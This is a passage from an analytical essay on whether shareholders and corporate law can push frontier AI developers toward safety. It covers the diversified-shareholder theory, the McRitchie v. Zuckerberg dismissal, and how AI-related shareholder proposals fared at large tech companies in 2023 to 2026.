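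Hart and Zingales reached a far more hopeful conclusion in a later model with Eleonora Broccardo. The $8 billion programme would cost the developer's shareholders $3 billion after subtracting the losses it avoids, or 0.3% of the company's value. Someone with $100 in the company would lose 30 cents, so she would lose little by voting for whatever was best for society. Bartlett and Bubb reply that if she has only 30 cents at stake and almost no chance of deciding the result, she also has no reason to read the proposal. They cite a study finding that only 11% of individual investors' accounts vote at annual meetings. The later model also assumes that her sense of responsibility stays the same however few shares she owns, whereas Hart and Zingales had assumed in 2017 that it shrinks with her stake.

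Managers would struggle to carry out either set of wishes. They know much more about their own company's sales than about damage to hundreds of other businesses, and their pay rewards them for their own company's performance. At the median large American company in 2011, a 1% rise in the share price made the chief executive about $500,000 richer. Bartlett and Bubb would rather get managers to stop neglecting their own company's long-run value, which is what enlightened shareholder value asks for. They accept that companies would still cause too much harm to outsiders.

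### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, asked a Delaware court to turn the diversified-shareholder argument into a legal duty. He alleged that Meta increased its profits by keeping people on its platforms in ways that harmed their mental health and society, and that this hurt the wider economy on which most of its shareholders depend. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded Class A shares, and many of them had to diversify by law. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled the company, held about $67.6 billion of its stock and stood to gain if Meta did well by harming other companies.

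The judge dismissed the case in April 2024. His opinion, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), explains that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, not as owners of a portfolio. Shareholders entrust directors with the capital they put into one firm, and the directors' task is to increase its value. Laster wrote that no Delaware court had felt the need to state this principle because it was so basic.

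McRitchie had suggested applying his rule only to companies large enough to affect the whole economy, which could well include frontier AI developers. Laster was not persuaded. Under McRitchie's theory, directors with large holdings in their own company would have had a conflict of interest, and courts might have had to decide whether their business decisions harmed the economy.

Laster did leave companies a way to adopt such a duty. A developer's charter could instruct its directors to serve diversified investors. But founders usually write the charter and tend to have most of their wealth in the company, so they have little financial reason to add that instruction.

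CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that boards may consider diversified shareholders' interests even though nobody can force them to. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whom Bartlett and Bubb cite, think directors would breach their duties if they sacrificed the company's value to benefit shareholders' other investments. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because the business judgment rule would probably protect a board that also claimed a long-run benefit for the company. But a fund that wants more safety has to persuade the directors or vote them out.

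### How shareholders vote on AI

In the United States, federal Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot. The votes are generally advisory. Companies have long been able to leave out proposals about "ordinary business", and in 1951 a court let the bus company Greyhound exclude one that called for desegregated buses. Since the late 1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has made an exception for proposals that raise important questions of public policy.

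Arjuna Capital, an activist investor, led proposals at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet about misinformation from generative AI. The Microsoft proposal won 21% of the vote in December 2023, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2024, a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI won 37.5%, Sustainable Investor reports. Neither Microsoft nor Apple has a controlling shareholder, so these figures are a reasonable guide to what investors thought of the proposals.

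Support at Alphabet and Meta is harder to interpret because insiders hold shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports that all ten shareholder proposals failed that June. One of them, which would have given every share one vote, received 31% of the vote, but an estimated 96% when the ten-vote shares are excluded. If the holders of those shares all opposed it, they cast about two-thirds of the votes. A safety proposal they opposed would therefore fail even if every other shareholder supported it, and 10% support could mean that almost a third of the other shareholders' votes were in favour.

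Meta is similar. When McRitchie sued, Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the equity. If all his shares had ten votes and everyone else's had one, he would have had 61% of the vote. At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, all ten shareholder proposals, including one on how the company uses data for AI, failed by wide margins, according to preliminary results reported by Barchart.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in thousands of companies, did support one of the proposals at Alphabet. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed the company to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. The fund's support fits the theory that highly diversified owners care about harm beyond a single company, but the fund may also have worried about Alphabet's own reputation.

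*Alphabet's Shareholder Meeting Reveals Governance Challenges in AI and Water Management* (Miller, 2026) reports that another unsuccessful proposal at Alphabet concerned oversight of AI risk. An investor database includes a similar proposal, PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, which asks Alphabet to write AI oversight into a formal charter. It argues that better oversight would make costly problems less likely and reduce the cost of fixing them. This is the ordinary business case for safety, so a shareholder who cared only about money could vote for the proposal.

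Other AI proposals have little to do with catastrophes. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in 2026 shareholders asked Amazon, Meta and Alphabet how they would keep their climate commitments as AI used more electricity, and all three boards recommended voting against the proposals. A report also costs companies this large almost nothing, so even the 37.5% support at Apple doesn't show that investors would give up returns to protect strangers. A vote on whether to delay a dangerous model, with an estimate of the lost profit on the ballot, would be a much better test.

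### Fewer chances to vote

Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the staff effectively withdrew from this process for 2026, and that submissions fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789. The staff's withdrawal can affect how many proposals reach a vote, as it did at Amazon. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (Glass Lewis) reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. The staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

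*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, the highest in recent years. The average can rise without investors becoming more sympathetic if unpopular proposals never reach the ballot. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that proposals about corporate governance still attracted much more support than environmental and social ones.

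The SEC has since proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* says investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" if states such as Delaware and Texas write their own rules. Some companies may keep allowing shareholder proposals voluntarily. Microsoft has agreed to do so through 2027, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*.

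Shareholders are still filing proposals about AI for the 2027 meetings. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the technology may pose existential risks to society. In its new proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the group asks how much revenue the companies earn from AI and how much they would need to justify what they have spent on it.
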